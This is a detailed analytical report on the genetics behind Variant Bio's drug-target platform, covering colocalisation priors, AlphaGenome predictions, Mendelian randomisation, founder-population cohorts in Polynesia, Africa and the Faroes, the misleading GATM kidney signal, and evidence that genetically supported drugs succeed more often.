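Researchers usually accept colocalisation when the probability of H4 exceeds 0.8, so the first example, at 0.87, passes. But halving p12 to 0.000005 lowers the probability to 0.77, and the same data fail. In *Eliciting priors and relaxing the single causal variant assumption in colocalisation analyses*, Wallace (2020) found that the higher value of p12 may be too generous and suggested the lower one. Her 2026 correction to that paper again described the lower value as a reasonable balance between missed and false findings. Most users don't seem to think about the choice, since 22 of the 25 applied studies that Wallace checked kept the software's default priors.

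The length of the stretch of DNA being tested also matters. As the stretch grows, the number of ways to pick two different variants rises faster than the number of ways to pick one, so H3 becomes more likely relative to H4 before the data are considered. With the priors in the example, H4 starts out 500 times as likely as H3 when there are three variants, but the two are about equally likely when there are 1,000. An agent that chooses how much DNA to include therefore influences the answer.

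Even so, a formal test is much better than matching peaks by eye. Giambartolomei's team re-examined 38 reported matches between cholesterol or other blood fats and gene activity in the liver, and their test supported 26. At three loci it favoured a different gene from the one originally reported, for example *SORT1* instead of *SYPL2*.

The same study shows how a good target can be missed. The gene *ANGPTL3* had 98 strongly associated variants in LD with one another, and its probability of sharing a variant with LDL cholesterol fell from 91% to 49% under a stricter prior. The team classed the result as doubtful. But *ANGPTL3* later proved to be a good target, and in 2021 the FDA approved evinacumab, a drug that blocks its protein and lowers LDL cholesterol.

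Colocalisation also can't distinguish between genes affected by the same variant. The variant near *SORT1* seems to change the activity of several neighbouring genes, including *PSRC1*, which researchers have used to name a heart failure locus. All colocalise with LDL cholesterol, though probably only one matters. Pullin and Wallace found a similar case in autoimmune disease, where one signal colocalised with both *NEK6* and *PSMB7*. When they gave variants near the start of each gene a higher prior, *NEK6* kept a probability of 0.98 and *PSMB7* fell to 0.42. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it assumes that eQTLs lie close to their genes, which is usually but not always true.

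Colocalisation often finds no matching gene at a GWAS locus. *Design and interpretation of eQTL-GWAS colocalisation studies* cites two analyses of gene activity in 49 tissues, which found a colocalising gene at 40% and 43% of loci. For the median trait, the share was about 20%. Variant Bio's agents will probably have to rank genes without this evidence at most loci.

### Predicting a variant's effect from the DNA sequence

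Sequence models are another way to study variants outside genes. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes a stretch of about one million DNA letters and predicts what cells will do with it, such as how much RNA they will make from each gene. To assess a variant, a researcher runs the model on both versions of the sequence, for example one with a C at the position and one with a T, and compares the predictions. If the model predicts much less RNA from gene X with the T, the variant may act by lowering X's expression.

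The two runs of the sequence model differ by a single letter of DNA, so a difference in their output can't come from a neighbouring variant, as an association in a GWAS can. The comparison also works for variants too rare for a QTL study. This could be useful to Variant Bio, although its release doesn't mention sequence models.

AlphaGenome learned mostly from tissue samples that mix many kinds of cell, and it struggles to distinguish closely related cell types. In November 2026, Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues announced a successor that addresses this in *AlphaGenome 2*. Users specify a cell type or state along with the DNA, and the model has learned from large collections of single-cell measurements. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues compared it with earlier models on known causal eQTLs in single cell types in the accompanying paper, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant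 effects across cell states*. With a cut-off at which 90% of its positive predictions were right, AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many of these eQTLs as the earlier models. They also published scores for about seven million common variants, along with predicted links between genes and the distant switches that control them.

Google DeepMind has also tried the original model on rare variants. Its *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) reports that the geneticist Gareth Hawkes grouped rare variants in 54,000 British participants by their predicted effects and found 22% more associations outside the coding parts of the genome. In a separate rare-disease project, the predictions pointed to a variant that makes cells assemble one gene's RNA wrongly, and laboratory experiments confirmed this effect.

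These models predict changes in a cell, many of which have no effect on health. A confident prediction that a variant halves the expression of gene X in the kidney doesn't establish that X causes kidney disease. But it is fairly independent evidence about which gene the variant acts on, because it doesn't depend on LD in the disease study.

### Mendelian randomisation and the direction of effect

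A drug company also wants to know how the disease would change if a drug raised or lowered the protein. Mendelian randomisation estimates this from people who naturally have more or less of the protein. The chance shuffling of DNA at conception takes the place of the random assignment to a drug or a placebo in a clinical trial.

With one variant, the estimate is a simple ratio:

effect of the protein on the disease = variant's effect on the disease ÷ variant's effect on the protein

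Suppose each copy of a T lowers the protein by 0.20 standard deviations and the log-odds of disease by 0.05. (The odds are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.) Dividing the effect on disease by the effect on the protein gives −0.05 ÷ −0.20 = 0.25. Each extra standard deviation of protein therefore multiplies the odds of disease by e^0.25, or about 1.28. More protein seems to be harmful, so the natural hypothesis is that a drug should block it. If the drug lowered the protein by one standard deviation, it would multiply the odds by 1 ÷ 1.28, or about 0.78.

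Dividing by the effect on the protein also magnifies the uncertainty. If the disease effect of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.01, the ratio has a standard error of 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.16 to 1.42. This interval is slightly too narrow because it treats the effect on the protein as exact.

The estimate depends on three assumptions:

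- Relevance. The variant must really be linked to the amount of protein. Researchers can check this directly.
- Exchangeability. People with and without the variant must be alike in other ways that affect the disease. This fails if, for instance, the variant is more common on an island where people also eat more salt. It also fails if the variant is in LD with another one that affects the disease separately.
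- Exclusion restriction. The variant must affect the disease only through the protein. Researchers can look for violations but can't rule them all out.

A variant that acts by several routes violates the last assumption. Suppose the T in the example also lowers blood pressure through a neighbouring gene, and that this accounts for 0.04 of the 0.05 drop in log-odds. The protein then accounts for only 0.01, so its true odds ratio is e^(0.01 ÷ 0.20), or 1.05, instead of 1.28, and the target is hardly worth pursuing. If the blood-pressure route lowered the log-odds by 0.07, the change in the protein must have raised them by 0.02, and a blocking drug would make patients worse. The GWAS would show the same total of −0.05 in all these cases.

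Researchers studying a trait such as cholesterol can use variants from across the genome and look for ones whose results differ from the rest. Zuber and colleagues did this with 75 variants linked to LDL cholesterol. Each standard deviation increase in LDL multiplied the odds of coronary heart disease by 1.53, and most variants gave roughly similar results. When only variants in and around *PCSK9*, a gene that successful drugs already target, were used, the estimate was 1.32.

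For Alzheimer's disease, the 75 variants gave an odds ratio of 1.27, but almost the whole effect came from two variants near *APOE*, a gene with a well-known influence on Alzheimer's. Without them, the odds ratio was 1.02, which is practically no effect, so the original result is weak evidence that high LDL causes dementia. A colocalisation test then gave a probability of more than 99.9% that LDL and Alzheimer's have separate causal variants at that locus.

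This check is much weaker for a single protein, because most of the useful variants lie in or near one gene and may share the same flaw. Colocalisation can catch some of the errors. Zuber's team describe a large study of blood proteins by Zheng and colleagues, in which Mendelian randomisation supported 413 links between a protein and a disease or other trait. Colocalisation supported only 283 (69%). Some of the other links may be real but have too little data to confirm them, while for others there was strong evidence that separate variants affect the protein and the trait.

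The signs in the ratio show whether a drug should raise or lower the protein. If less protein goes with less disease, a drug should lower it, and if less protein goes with more disease, a drug should raise it. But the amount of a protein in the blood can differ from its activity in the body. For example, one variant of *IL6R*, the gene for a receptor involved in inflammation, makes cells shed more of the receptor into the blood, leaving less on their surface. People with this variant have more of the protein in their blood but less signalling through it, and a lower risk of heart disease. The variant's effect therefore resembles that of drugs that block the receptor, but an agent that used only the blood level would conclude that a drug should raise it.

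The measure used for a disease can also mislead. For example, variants near *GATM* seem to change how much creatinine the body makes rather than how well the kidneys clear it.

### Looking for safety problems

If a variant has a similar effect to a drug, its carriers' other traits may hint at the drug's side effects. Zuber and colleagues give the example of a rare variant in *F10*, a gene for a blood-clotting protein. Drugs such as apixaban block the active form of this protein to prevent clots. The variant was associated with fewer clots in the lungs (p = 0.0006) and more bleeding around the brain (p = 0.031), and bleeding is a known side effect of these drugs. Each p-value is the probability of an association at least that strong if the variant had no effect.

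The researchers found a p-value of 0.031 convincing because they already knew what the drugs do. An agent checking a new target doesn't have that knowledge, and it may check many traits. *Leveraging large-scale biobanks for therapeutic target discovery* (Ferolito, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used data on 2,003 traits. With that many, about 100 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. The usual correction divides 0.05 by the number of traits, which gives a cut-off of 0.000025. Neither of the *F10* results would pass it, so a scan using this cut-off would have missed both the drugs' benefit and their main danger.

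No cut-off is perfect. One sensible approach is to use a looser cut-off for traits related to the organs where the gene is active, and a stricter one for all other traits. Variant Bio hasn't said how its agents choose a cut-off.

Safety scans can leave a warning unresolved, as they did for *PCSK9*. An earlier Mendelian randomisation study found that lowering LDL through *PCSK9* might raise the risk of Alzheimer's, with an odds ratio of about 1.45 per standard deviation of LDL. Zuber's team tested the locus for colocalisation and found only a 1% probability that LDL and Alzheimer's shared a variant there. But no variant in the region was strongly linked to Alzheimer's, so the data were again weak, and the result didn't establish that the drugs are safe. An agent could fairly report either result, but reporting only one would mislead the reader.

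A genetic association that suggests a side effect may also be due to a neighbouring gene. *Investigating the potential impact of PCSK9-inhibitors on mood disorders* included a colocalisation test for *USP24*, which lies close to *PCSK9*. If a variant affects mood through *USP24*, a drug that blocks PCSK9 wouldn't have that effect.

Scanning a single variant can also miss effects. *GLP1R* is the target of drugs that treat both diabetes and obesity. It has separate variants for type 2 diabetes and body mass index, and the probability that the two traits share a variant is below 1%. Someone who scanned only the diabetes variant might not learn that a drug targeting the gene would also cause weight loss. A thorough agent would check every independent variant in a gene.

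Genetic scans can't detect harm that comes from a drug's chemistry, such as liver damage from a compound that also binds to other proteins. They also have little statistical power for rare diseases, because even a biobank with 500,000 people may contain only a few dozen cases. A scan that finds no harm therefore shouldn't replace any pre-trial safety tests.

### A lifetime with a variant and a few years on a drug

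A person carries a variant from conception, but usually starts a drug in middle age or later. The variant typically has a small effect and the drug a large one. These differences affect the drug's likely benefit and harm.

A variant's effect can be larger than a drug's because the variant acts for life. If a protein damages the kidneys slowly over 50 years, people who have always had less of it may be much healthier at 60. A drug started at 60 may help little if most of the damage is permanent. Most disease GWAS also compare people with and without a disease, so they identify causes of getting it. Drug trials usually enrol people who are already ill, and the protein that starts a disease may not be the one that makes it worse.

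Early development causes other problems. A protein might matter only while the kidneys are forming, in which case blocking it in an adult would do nothing. Or the body might adapt to a lifelong shortage of a protein by making more of a similar one, hiding a side effect that would appear if a drug suddenly removed the protein.

A drug may also change a protein's level far more than a genetic variant does. In the worked example, the variant lowered the protein by 0.20 standard deviations, while a strong drug might lower it by 3, or 15 times as much. Extending the line that far predicts an odds ratio of 0.47, but the study has no evidence about levels that low, where the benefit might level off or a new side effect might appear. For choosing a target, the direction of the estimated effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Zuber and colleagues note that some researchers use the estimate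 only to test whether the protein has an effect.

### Does anchoring on the genome establish causation?

In an older description of its platform, Variant Bio said the platform colocalises GWAS with QTLs "to identify causal genes". Giambartolomei and colleagues, who introduced coloc, were more cautious, writing that a high probability of H4 "is a measure of correlation, not causality". *Multi-tissue expression and splicing data*, a study of bowel cancer genes, similarly states that a shared variant is necessary but not sufficient for a causal relationship.

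The company is right that genetics removes some important sources of error, because illness and habits such as smoking don't change the DNA a person inherited. If a well-run GWAS finds a variant linked to kidney disease, something at that locus probably affects the risk.

But this shows only that the locus affects the disease, and a drug company needs to know whether a particular protein does. For example, the protein cystatin C builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If a variant damages the kidneys through an unrelated gene, people who carry it will have more kidney disease and, as a result, more cystatin C. The two traits will colocalise because they share a causal variant, even though removing cystatin C would not cure the disease. So even when an analysis starts from the genome, researchers can mistake an effect of the disease for a cause.

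This risk is lower if the variant lies in or next to the gene for the protein itself, because it then more likely changes the protein first and the disease afterwards. Researchers can also run Mendelian randomisation in both directions, as in *Efficient candidate drug target discovery through proteogenomics in a Scottish cohort*, where only links that passed this check were tested for colocalisation. Neither step rules out that the variant also affects the disease by a route other than the protein. Zuber and colleagues argue that Mendelian randomisation supports a causal conclusion only because of the assumptions the analyst makes.

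Agreement between the tests is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because fine-mapping, colocalisation and Mendelian randomisation can all use the same disease GWAS. An error in that study would affect all three. If an agent reported that a target had passed three tests, a scientist should ask how many separate datasets they used. A second variant in the same gene with a matching effect would add more support than agreement between tests that share data, as would the same finding in another population. Scientists can also edit the variant in cells from the relevant tissue and measure what changes, which directly tests whether it acts on the proposed gene.

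## What the published studies of Variant Bio's cohorts found

Variant Bio and its research partners have published genetic studies of people in French Polynesia, South Africa, Madagascar and the Faroe Islands. Variant Bio's *Publications* lists 13 papers, four of them about sharing benefits or results with communities. The studies are small by current standards, with about 1,000 people in the largest cohorts and 40 in the smallest. The company is relying on small studies in well-chosen populations to find variants that much larger studies elsewhere miss.

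### Why the choice of population matters

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.01% on a mainland, so that one in every 10,000 copies of that piece of DNA carries it. If 25 people leave to settle an island, they bring 50 copies between them. If one of those copies has the variant, its frequency on the island starts at 2%. Geneticists call this kind of change a founder effect.

Since each person has two copies, the chance of carrying at least one variant copy is 1 − (1 − frequency)². For a study of 1,000 people, that gives:

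| | Frequency of 2% | Frequency of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected carriers | 39.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of finding no carrier at all | practically zero | 82% |
| People needed for about 40 carriers | 1,010 | 200,000 |

Among 1,000 people, a variant with a frequency of 2% has about 40 carriers, which is enough to detect only large effects. GWAS usually require a p-value below 0.00000005 because they test so many variants. To have an even chance of meeting that threshold, each copy of the variant would have to shift a trait by almost 0.9 standard deviations. Some variants change the level of a protein or metabolite that much, but few affect a common disease so strongly. This is a good reason for Variant Bio to measure molecules as well as diseases in its cohorts.

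Large biobanks can partly make up for a variant's low frequency. One with 500,000 participants would include about 100 carriers of the 0.01% variant, more than the island study. The island study still has an advantage when the variant doesn't occur in the biobank's population, or when the measurements are too expensive for 500,000 people.

Luck determines which variants become common in a founder population. A variant with a frequency of 0.01% has only about a 0.5% chance of being among 50 founding copies, so most rare variants never reach the island. A company that wants a useful variant in a certain gene can't expect to find it in a given founder population, but its odds improve if it works with many populations.

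Another reason to study underrepresented populations applies whether or not they have a small group of founders. Some variants are common across much of Africa and almost absent from Europe, so a study of Europeans can't measure their effects, however large it is. The same is true of some Pacific variants. In *Polynesian Study Yields New Clues to Genetic Causes of High Cholesterol*, Hydzik describes a study by the University of Pittsburgh and partners, including the Samoan health research community, that linked cholesterol to a variant fairly common in Polynesians and extremely rare in most other populations. Research from outside the company therefore supports Variant Bio's basic argument.

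### Mid-pass sequencing

The cheapest way to study many genomes is to test a fixed list of known variants. This works badly in a population whose variants nobody has catalogued, because the list leaves out many of the interesting ones. Sequencing finds them but costs more, largely because laboratories read each position many times, often about 30, to avoid mistakes.

Variant Bio and the University of Otago developed a compromise called mid-pass sequencing and tried it on DNA from Māori and Pacific people. The laboratory reads each position fewer times, and software fills the gaps. If someone has a C on one copy of a chromosome and a T on the other, each reading picks up one of the two at random. With five readings, there is a 6% chance of missing one of the letters. With 30 readings, this almost never happens.

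The software corrects such errors through imputation, which looks for other people who share the surrounding stretch of DNA. If those people all have a T at the position in question, this person probably does too. Imputation should work well in founder populations, where people share long stretches, but it can't help much with a variant that only one participant carries. Mid-pass sequencing therefore suits a search for variants that have become fairly common in one place.

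### French Polynesia

Gout, a painful form of arthritis in which urate crystals build up in the joints, affects almost 15% of adults in French Polynesia. In a cohort focused on gout, Variant Bio and its partners sequenced the genomes of 1,043 people and measured metabolites and gene activity in their blood. They found hundreds of genetic variants, rare or absent in global reference data, that change metabolite levels, gene activity or splicing (the way cells assemble RNA).

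One of these variants disrupts *ANGPTL8* and lowers blood fats and markers of inflammation. This is useful to drug developers because it suggests that a drug should block the gene's protein. The gene was already known as a possible drug target, and its protein works together with the ANGPTL3 protein, which the approved drug evinacumab blocks. The Polynesian variant adds human evidence for this known mechanism, and its link with inflammation may be more interesting.

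Researchers usually label one well-known gout locus *SLC2A9*, after a gene whose protein transports urate. The team combined molecular and health data and concluded that a neighbouring gene, *WDR1*, also contributes to gout. But one variant may change the activity of both genes, as seems to happen near *SORT1*, so *WDR1* needs testing in cells or animals before anyone treats it as a drug target.

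The team also linked a variant in *LRMDA* to type 2 diabetes, and found a signal near the alpha-globin genes that suggests thalassaemia trait, a usually mild inherited red blood cell condition. The alpha-globin finding may be more useful to doctors reading blood tests than to drug developers.

These results come from a cohort of 1,043 people, which is tiny compared with the largest public studies. *A genome-wide association analysis reveals new pathogenic pathways in gout* covers 2.6 million people, including 120,295 with gout, and reports 377 loci. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* (2024) covers 2.5 million people, including 428,452 with diabetes, and reports 611 loci. The smaller cohort can't find as many loci, but its strengths are variants that are common in the local population and molecular measurements from the same people.

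If researchers recruit many people because they have gout, the cohort will differ from the general population in weight, diet and medicines. A variant that affects gout may then appear to affect one of those traits. Analysts can adjust for some of these differences, but a second cohort recruited differently would provide more convincing evidence.

A larger study is under way, with a target of 2,750 participants at six sites. Lille Catholic University is in charge and Variant Bio is a collaborator, according to DecenTrialz's *Landscape of Gout in French Polynesia*, a copy of the study's registry entry. According to TrialX, which also reproduces registry entries, the researchers plan to expand the existing cohort and follow the effects of high urate over time. If they analyse the new participants separately, they can check the *LRMDA* and *WDR1* findings. Pooling everyone would give more power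 to find new variants, but would be a weaker check on those findings.

### Founder effects across Polynesia

In October 2026, Variant Bio's scientists and academic partners, including Alexander Ioannidis of Stanford, published a study in *Science* of how people settled the Pacific. They analysed whole genomes from 1,050 people across French Polynesia and data from Rapa Nui (Easter Island), Hawaiʻi, Samoa and Tonga (Greenwood, 2026, *Ancient migration linked to genetic health risks for Native Hawaiians*). Many of the 1,050 may also be in the gout cohort, so the two papers may not be independent.

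Settlers moved from island to island in small groups, and each group carried only part of the previous island's genetic diversity. The researchers estimate that these founder effects combined were at least ten times as strong as those in Finland, the standard European example. They also found that Native Hawaiians and the people of Rapa Nui are each other's closest genetic relatives, with earlier roots in Mangareva, although Hawaiʻi and Rapa Nui are 7,000 kilometres apart. EconoTimes' *Genome Study Finds Close Ancestral Link Between Hawaiʻi and Rapa Nui* (2026) notes that the genetic data can't establish the settlers' route.

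The most striking medical finding is a variant that disables *FAN1*, a gene involved in DNA repair. It is the best published support for Variant Bio's choice of populations, because it has a frequency above 1% in Eastern Polynesia but is absent from gnomAD, a public database of variants from hundreds of thousands of people.

*FAN1* may not be a good drug target. People with two disabled copies can develop a rare kidney disease, so blocking the protein would be the wrong approach, and replacing a missing protein is usually hard. At a frequency of 1%, about one person in 10,000 has two disabled copies, or 28 people in a population of 280,000, roughly that of French Polynesia. The study's 1,050 participants would be expected to include about 21 people with one disabled copy and probably nobody with two. It therefore had little chance of measuring how having two disabled copies affects Polynesians'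 health.

Screening is a more immediate use. Some of the globally rare variants are common enough in Eastern Polynesians to justify it, according to SciTechDaily's *A 1,000-Year-Old DNA Mystery Links Hawaii and Easter Island* (2026), a reprint of a Stanford Medicine article. Finns already have genetic tests designed around their founder variants.

### South Africa and Madagascar

Most maps of how variants affect gene activity come from people of European ancestry. Variant Bio and its partners made the Southern African Blood Regulatory resource, a map for South Africans, using genomes and blood RNA from over 600 people in three South Eastern Bantu-speaking groups. It includes variants linked to gene expression levels (eQTLs), variants that change splicing, and variants whose effects depend on the mix of cells in the blood. The researchers estimated that mix from the RNA, since each type of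 blood cell has its own pattern of active genes.

They then used colocalisation to suggest causal genes at loci from African association studies. An agent investigating one of those loci could use the map the same way. The map covers only blood, though, and with about 600 people it will miss many weaker effects.

The team published the full summary results, so outside scientists, including those at rival companies, can check them and use them in their own research. If a partner's question is about the blood of South Africans, paying for Inference gives it only convenience or access to other data.

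The Madagascar study is much smaller, with 264 people from three places on the island. Researchers used mid-pass sequencing and found that high blood pressure was common, particularly in the Southern Highlands. Before the GWAS, they removed close relatives, who share many variants and can make an association look stronger than it is. They reported several associations with body composition in the remaining 214 people. Many of the variants involved occur only in people with some African ancestry.

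With 214 people, even a variant at a frequency of 10% would need to shift a trait by about 0.8 standard deviations per copy to have a 50% chance of passing the usual significance threshold. For body mass index, if the standard deviation were 4 units, that would be roughly 9 kilograms per copy for someone 1.65 metres tall. Known common variants have much smaller effects. Some of the associations that pass in such a small study may be real, but their estimated effects are probably too large, because an association is more likely to pass when chance exaggerates it. This problem is called the winner's curse.

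Location is another concern because health differed between the three sites. If the frequencies of many variants also differed, a difference in diet could look like a genetic effect. Standard methods correct for this by comparing people of similar ancestry, but a cohort of 214 provides few such comparisons. The study did show that researchers can collect usable genomes in Madagascar at modest cost, but its associations are best treated as preliminary.

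### The Faroe Islands

About 54,000 people live in the Faroe Islands, most of them descended from a small group of settlers from Scandinavia and the British Isles. *Faroese whole genomes provide insight into ancestry and recent selection* (*eLife*, June 2026) is a pilot study in which Hamid, Mortensen and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 40 islanders. They started with 1,541 volunteers, used family records going back to about 1650 to find 332 who weren't closely related, and chose five to eight from each of six regions.

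When long stretches of a person's two copies of DNA are identical, the parents usually shared a fairly recent ancestor. Identical stretches of more than a million letters covered 82.5 million letters of the average Faroese genome, compared with 63.9 million in Finns, which suggests that the Faroese went through a stronger or more recent population bottleneck than the Finns did. The Faroe Islands are therefore a good place to study diseases that require two copies of a variant.

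The researchers found 35 variants that probably affect a protein and that occurred at least twice in the Faroese sample but never in the Finnish or northern European comparison groups. Some of the 35 probably exist elsewhere, because the comparison groups contained only 289 people. A variant with a frequency of 0.1% in northern Europe would have a 56% chance of being absent from a group that size.

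The frequencies are also rough. Two copies among 40 people give an estimate of 2.5%, but the true frequency could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 9%.

At least one of the 35 variants causes disease. It lies in the gene *AGL* and leads to glycogen storage disease type IIIA, which is thought to be more common in the Faroes than anywhere else. Other researchers had reported this variant in 2001, so the result isn't a new discovery, but it confirms that the method can find a real disease variant.

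The evidence for *SERPINB10* is much weaker. Hamid and colleagues suggest that a Faroese variant in this gene may raise the risk of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. They cite a different variant in the gene that was associated with the disease in UK Biobank (p = 0.00025). In a scan of 2,000 unrelated traits, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 40% of the time. A third gene, *CCDC168*, has far stronger associations with pressure inside the eye, but these also came from UK Biobank.

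In a report *eLife* published alongside the paper, one reviewer questioned why Hamid and colleagues had examined *HLA-B*, an immune gene. One group of its versions, HLA-B\*27, occurs in 80–90% of people with ankylosing spondylitis. The researchers wanted to know whether HLA-B\*27 was unusually common in the Faroes, because their recruitment data hinted that the disease was. The reviewer replied that no published evidence supported that hint, so there was nothing to explain. The researchers kept the analysis in the revised paper but wrote that the higher prevalence still needed a formal study. The reviewer still considered the analysis "preliminary".

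The criticism is fair, and the sample was also too small to settle the question. HLA-B\*27 made up five of the 80 copies (6.25%), which is within the 2–7.6% range of other European groups, but the true frequency could be anywhere from 2% to 14%.

The same reviewer complained that outsiders couldn't get the data, which "does substantially reduce the value of the paper". The authors responded by publishing summary results. They kept individual genomes under restricted access because participants' consent requires it and people in such a small population would be easy to identify. Researchers can apply for access, but only for non-commercial work. The reasons for these restrictions are sensible, but the restrictions make the findings harder to check. The journal's editors still called the study "useful" and its analyses "convincing".

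### A misleading kidney signal

Variant Bio's work on *GATM* shows how a correct genetic result can lead researchers to the wrong drug target. This matters particularly for the company because its partnership with Boehringer Ingelheim began with kidney disease.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, which comes from creatine in the muscles. According to NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute, the method relies on muscles making creatinine at a constant rate. If they do, more creatinine in the blood means the kidneys are removing less.

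*GATM* carries the instructions for an enzyme that controls how fast the body makes creatine. Certain variants common in people of African ancestry increase the gene's activity. Their carriers make more creatine, which leads to more creatinine in the blood, and their kidneys look worse on the test than they are. Metabolon's *Rethinking eGFR Across Populations* summarises a talk in which Olivia Gray of Variant Bio presented this chain of events. Her team combined genomes, detailed kidney measurements and metabolites, and found that the variants lower the estimated filtration rate without changing true kidney function. (Metabolon sells metabolite measurements, so it has an interest in promoting the example.)

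A modest change in how much creatinine the body makes can affect a diagnosis. Under the equation US researchers introduced in 2021, a 50-year-old man with 1.3 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood has an estimated filtration rate of 67. If his body made 10% more creatinine and his kidneys worked just as well, the estimate would fall to just under 60. A rate below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease.

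#### How the search for a target goes wrong

Suppose an agent looks for kidney targets in African data and finds a very strong association between *GATM* and the estimated filtration rate. Colocalisation supports the idea that a single variant affects both the gene's activity and the filtration rate. Mendelian randomisation suggests that more *GATM* activity worsens kidney function, so the agent recommends a drug that blocks the GATM enzyme.

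Each calculation could be right and the drug would still not help the kidneys. It would improve patients' test results by reducing the supply of creatine, which lowers creatinine. A clinical trial that relied on creatinine might therefore appear to succeed.

The risk is realistic because *GATM* is prominent in these studies. *Discovery and fine-mapping of kidney function loci in first genome-wide association study* reported an African-specific variant at *GATM* with a frequency of 48% in Uganda. *Meta-analysis of African ancestry genome-wide association studies identified novel locus* found its strongest signal near *GATM*. In *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function*, *GATM* was the only independent locus in the data from continental Africa. When that project added people of African ancestry from elsewhere, it found three previously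 unreported loci, two of which lie on either side of *GATM*.

Semafor's *Major kidney genomic study in Africa finds new risk factors* (2026) overstated that project's findings when it described the new variants as "driving chronic kidney disease" and as potential drug targets. Some may be, but an association with creatinine doesn't establish it.

#### Checking with cystatin C

The kidneys also clear cystatin C, which the body makes independently of creatine, so the two markers together can distinguish several explanations:

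| What the variant does | Creatinine | Cystatin C | Filtration measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the kidneys filter less | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Makes the body produce more creatinine | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Makes the body produce more cystatin C | Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged |

*Genome-wide association analysis of cystatin-C kidney function in continental Africa* tested 5,877 Ugandans using cystatin C and found three signals, none of them at *GATM*. Since the *GATM* variant is so common in Uganda, a sizeable effect on filtration should have been fairly easy to see. One of the three signals was at *CST3*, the gene for cystatin C, and is probably the same kind of artefact as the *GATM* signal for creatinine. An agent should look for signals that appear with both markers, or use direct measurements of filtration if it has them, because replacing creatinine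 with cystatin C would only replace one false target with another.

Another check is to look at severe disease, which doctors can recognise without relying as much on creatinine. *Polymorphism in the GATM Locus Associated with Dialysis-Independent Chronic Kidney Disease* found that a *GATM* variant was more common in patients with milder chronic kidney disease but not in those who needed dialysis. The researchers suggested that the two groups may differ genetically. A simpler explanation is that the variant raises creatinine enough to put some people over the diagnostic threshold.

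The other check is to follow people over time, since extra creatinine production would lower the estimate of kidney function without making it fall faster each year. *From GWAS Signals to Causal Genes in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that only some of the loci found using one-off measurements are associated with a later loss of kidney function.

Two variants in *APOL1* raise the risk of progressive kidney disease in people of African ancestry, according to the *KDIGO 2025 APOL1 Conference Report* (2025), so an agent should not dismiss every kidney signal that is common in this group. It needs to keep *APOL1* and discard *GATM*, although both might appear in its results as African variants with strong links to poor kidney function.

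*Measurement of kidney function in Malawi, South Africa, and Uganda* compared the usual estimates with direct measurements in 2,578 people and found that creatinine made kidneys look healthier than they were, so the *GATM* result doesn't mean that doctors generally overdiagnose kidney disease in Africa. Direct measurement and cystatin C both put the share of people with a filtration rate below 60 at more than double the creatinine-based figure. *Widely-used kidney function tests may underestimate scale of kidney disease in Africa*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, suggests that low protein intake, short stature and low muscle mass reduce creatinine. *GATM* variants and low muscle mass shift the estimate in opposite directions, and the balance differs from one population to another.

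### Replication and public data

The *GATM* finding has the best independent support. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* reached much the same conclusion using data from 18,979 participants in All of Us, a large US research programme. The leading variant's frequency was 41% on African-ancestry DNA and 0.1% on European-ancestry DNA. Fine-mapping left 14 candidate variants, and an earlier study of African Americans' blood had linked 13 of them to higher *GATM* activity. A score based on ten variants fully accounted for the association between African ancestry and higher creatinine.

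Researchers working without Variant Bio found the *GATM* signal in Uganda, and others used a public US resource to trace it to the gene's activity. Variant Bio added measurements of metabolites and kidney function, which help show why the signal is misleading. The independent work strengthens the science but weakens the case for private data, because the variant is common enough that a company without its own cohort could have learned most of this.

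Public data are much less useful for variants like the one in *FAN1*, whose effects are hard to replicate. If a variant exists only in Eastern Polynesia, researchers can confirm its effects only in other Eastern Polynesians, and few cohorts include them. Researchers can also look for other variants in the same gene in other populations, as Hamid and colleagues did with UK Biobank, or test the variant in cells. Either approach would help, but it wouldn't replicate the original observation.

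The published papers also cover only part of Variant Bio's work. Its *Research Partnerships* describes projects that don't appear in its list of published genetic results, such as a study of the nerve disease ALS across India. A company has commercial reasons to keep its most promising targets private, so the unpublished results could be better than the published ones, but outsiders can't tell whether they are.

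### Whether the agents took part

None of the summaries in Variant Bio's list of publications mentions Inference or AI agents. In their methods, Hamid and colleagues list standard genetics programs and an in-house pipeline for processing DNA reads, but no language model. The published studies therefore support the value of the data behind the platform and, to some extent, the skill of the scientists who chose the populations, but they provide no evidence that the agents can find or check a target.

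The *GATM* locus would be a useful test of the agents. Variant Bio could give them the creatinine results and see whether they request cystatin C results before recommending a drug. It would have to hide the gene's name so that the agents couldn't recall the answer.

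## Whether drugs with genetic support succeed more often

A drug has genetic support if human genetic evidence links its target to the disease that its developer wants to treat. Cholesterol drugs that block PCSK9 are an example. If supported drugs succeed more often than others, it makes sense for geneticists or AI agents to search genetic data for targets. Several teams have used records of past drug programmes to check whether they do. Their results are the main outside evidence for Variant Bio's approach, although none of the teams studied Inference.

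### Three comparisons of past programmes

*The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications* (Nelson, Tipney and colleagues, 2015) compares two lists. The first, drawn from the commercial drug development database Pharmaprojects, pairs drug targets with diseases, such as PCSK9 with high cholesterol. The second, drawn from genetic studies, pairs genes with traits. A drug pair counts as supported if the second list has the same gene with a similar enough trait.

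A drug database might list "heart attack" where a genetic study uses "coronary artery disease", so the team needed a rule for deciding when two conditions were similar enough to match. They translated both names into MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary arranged in a hierarchy, and used a formula to score how close the two terms were from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a match.

Among well-studied diseases, 2.0% of pairs in preclinical research had genetic support, compared with 8.2% of pairs with an approved drug. One would expect this difference if unsupported pairs drop out faster. The team estimated that choosing supported targets could double the success rate in clinical trials.

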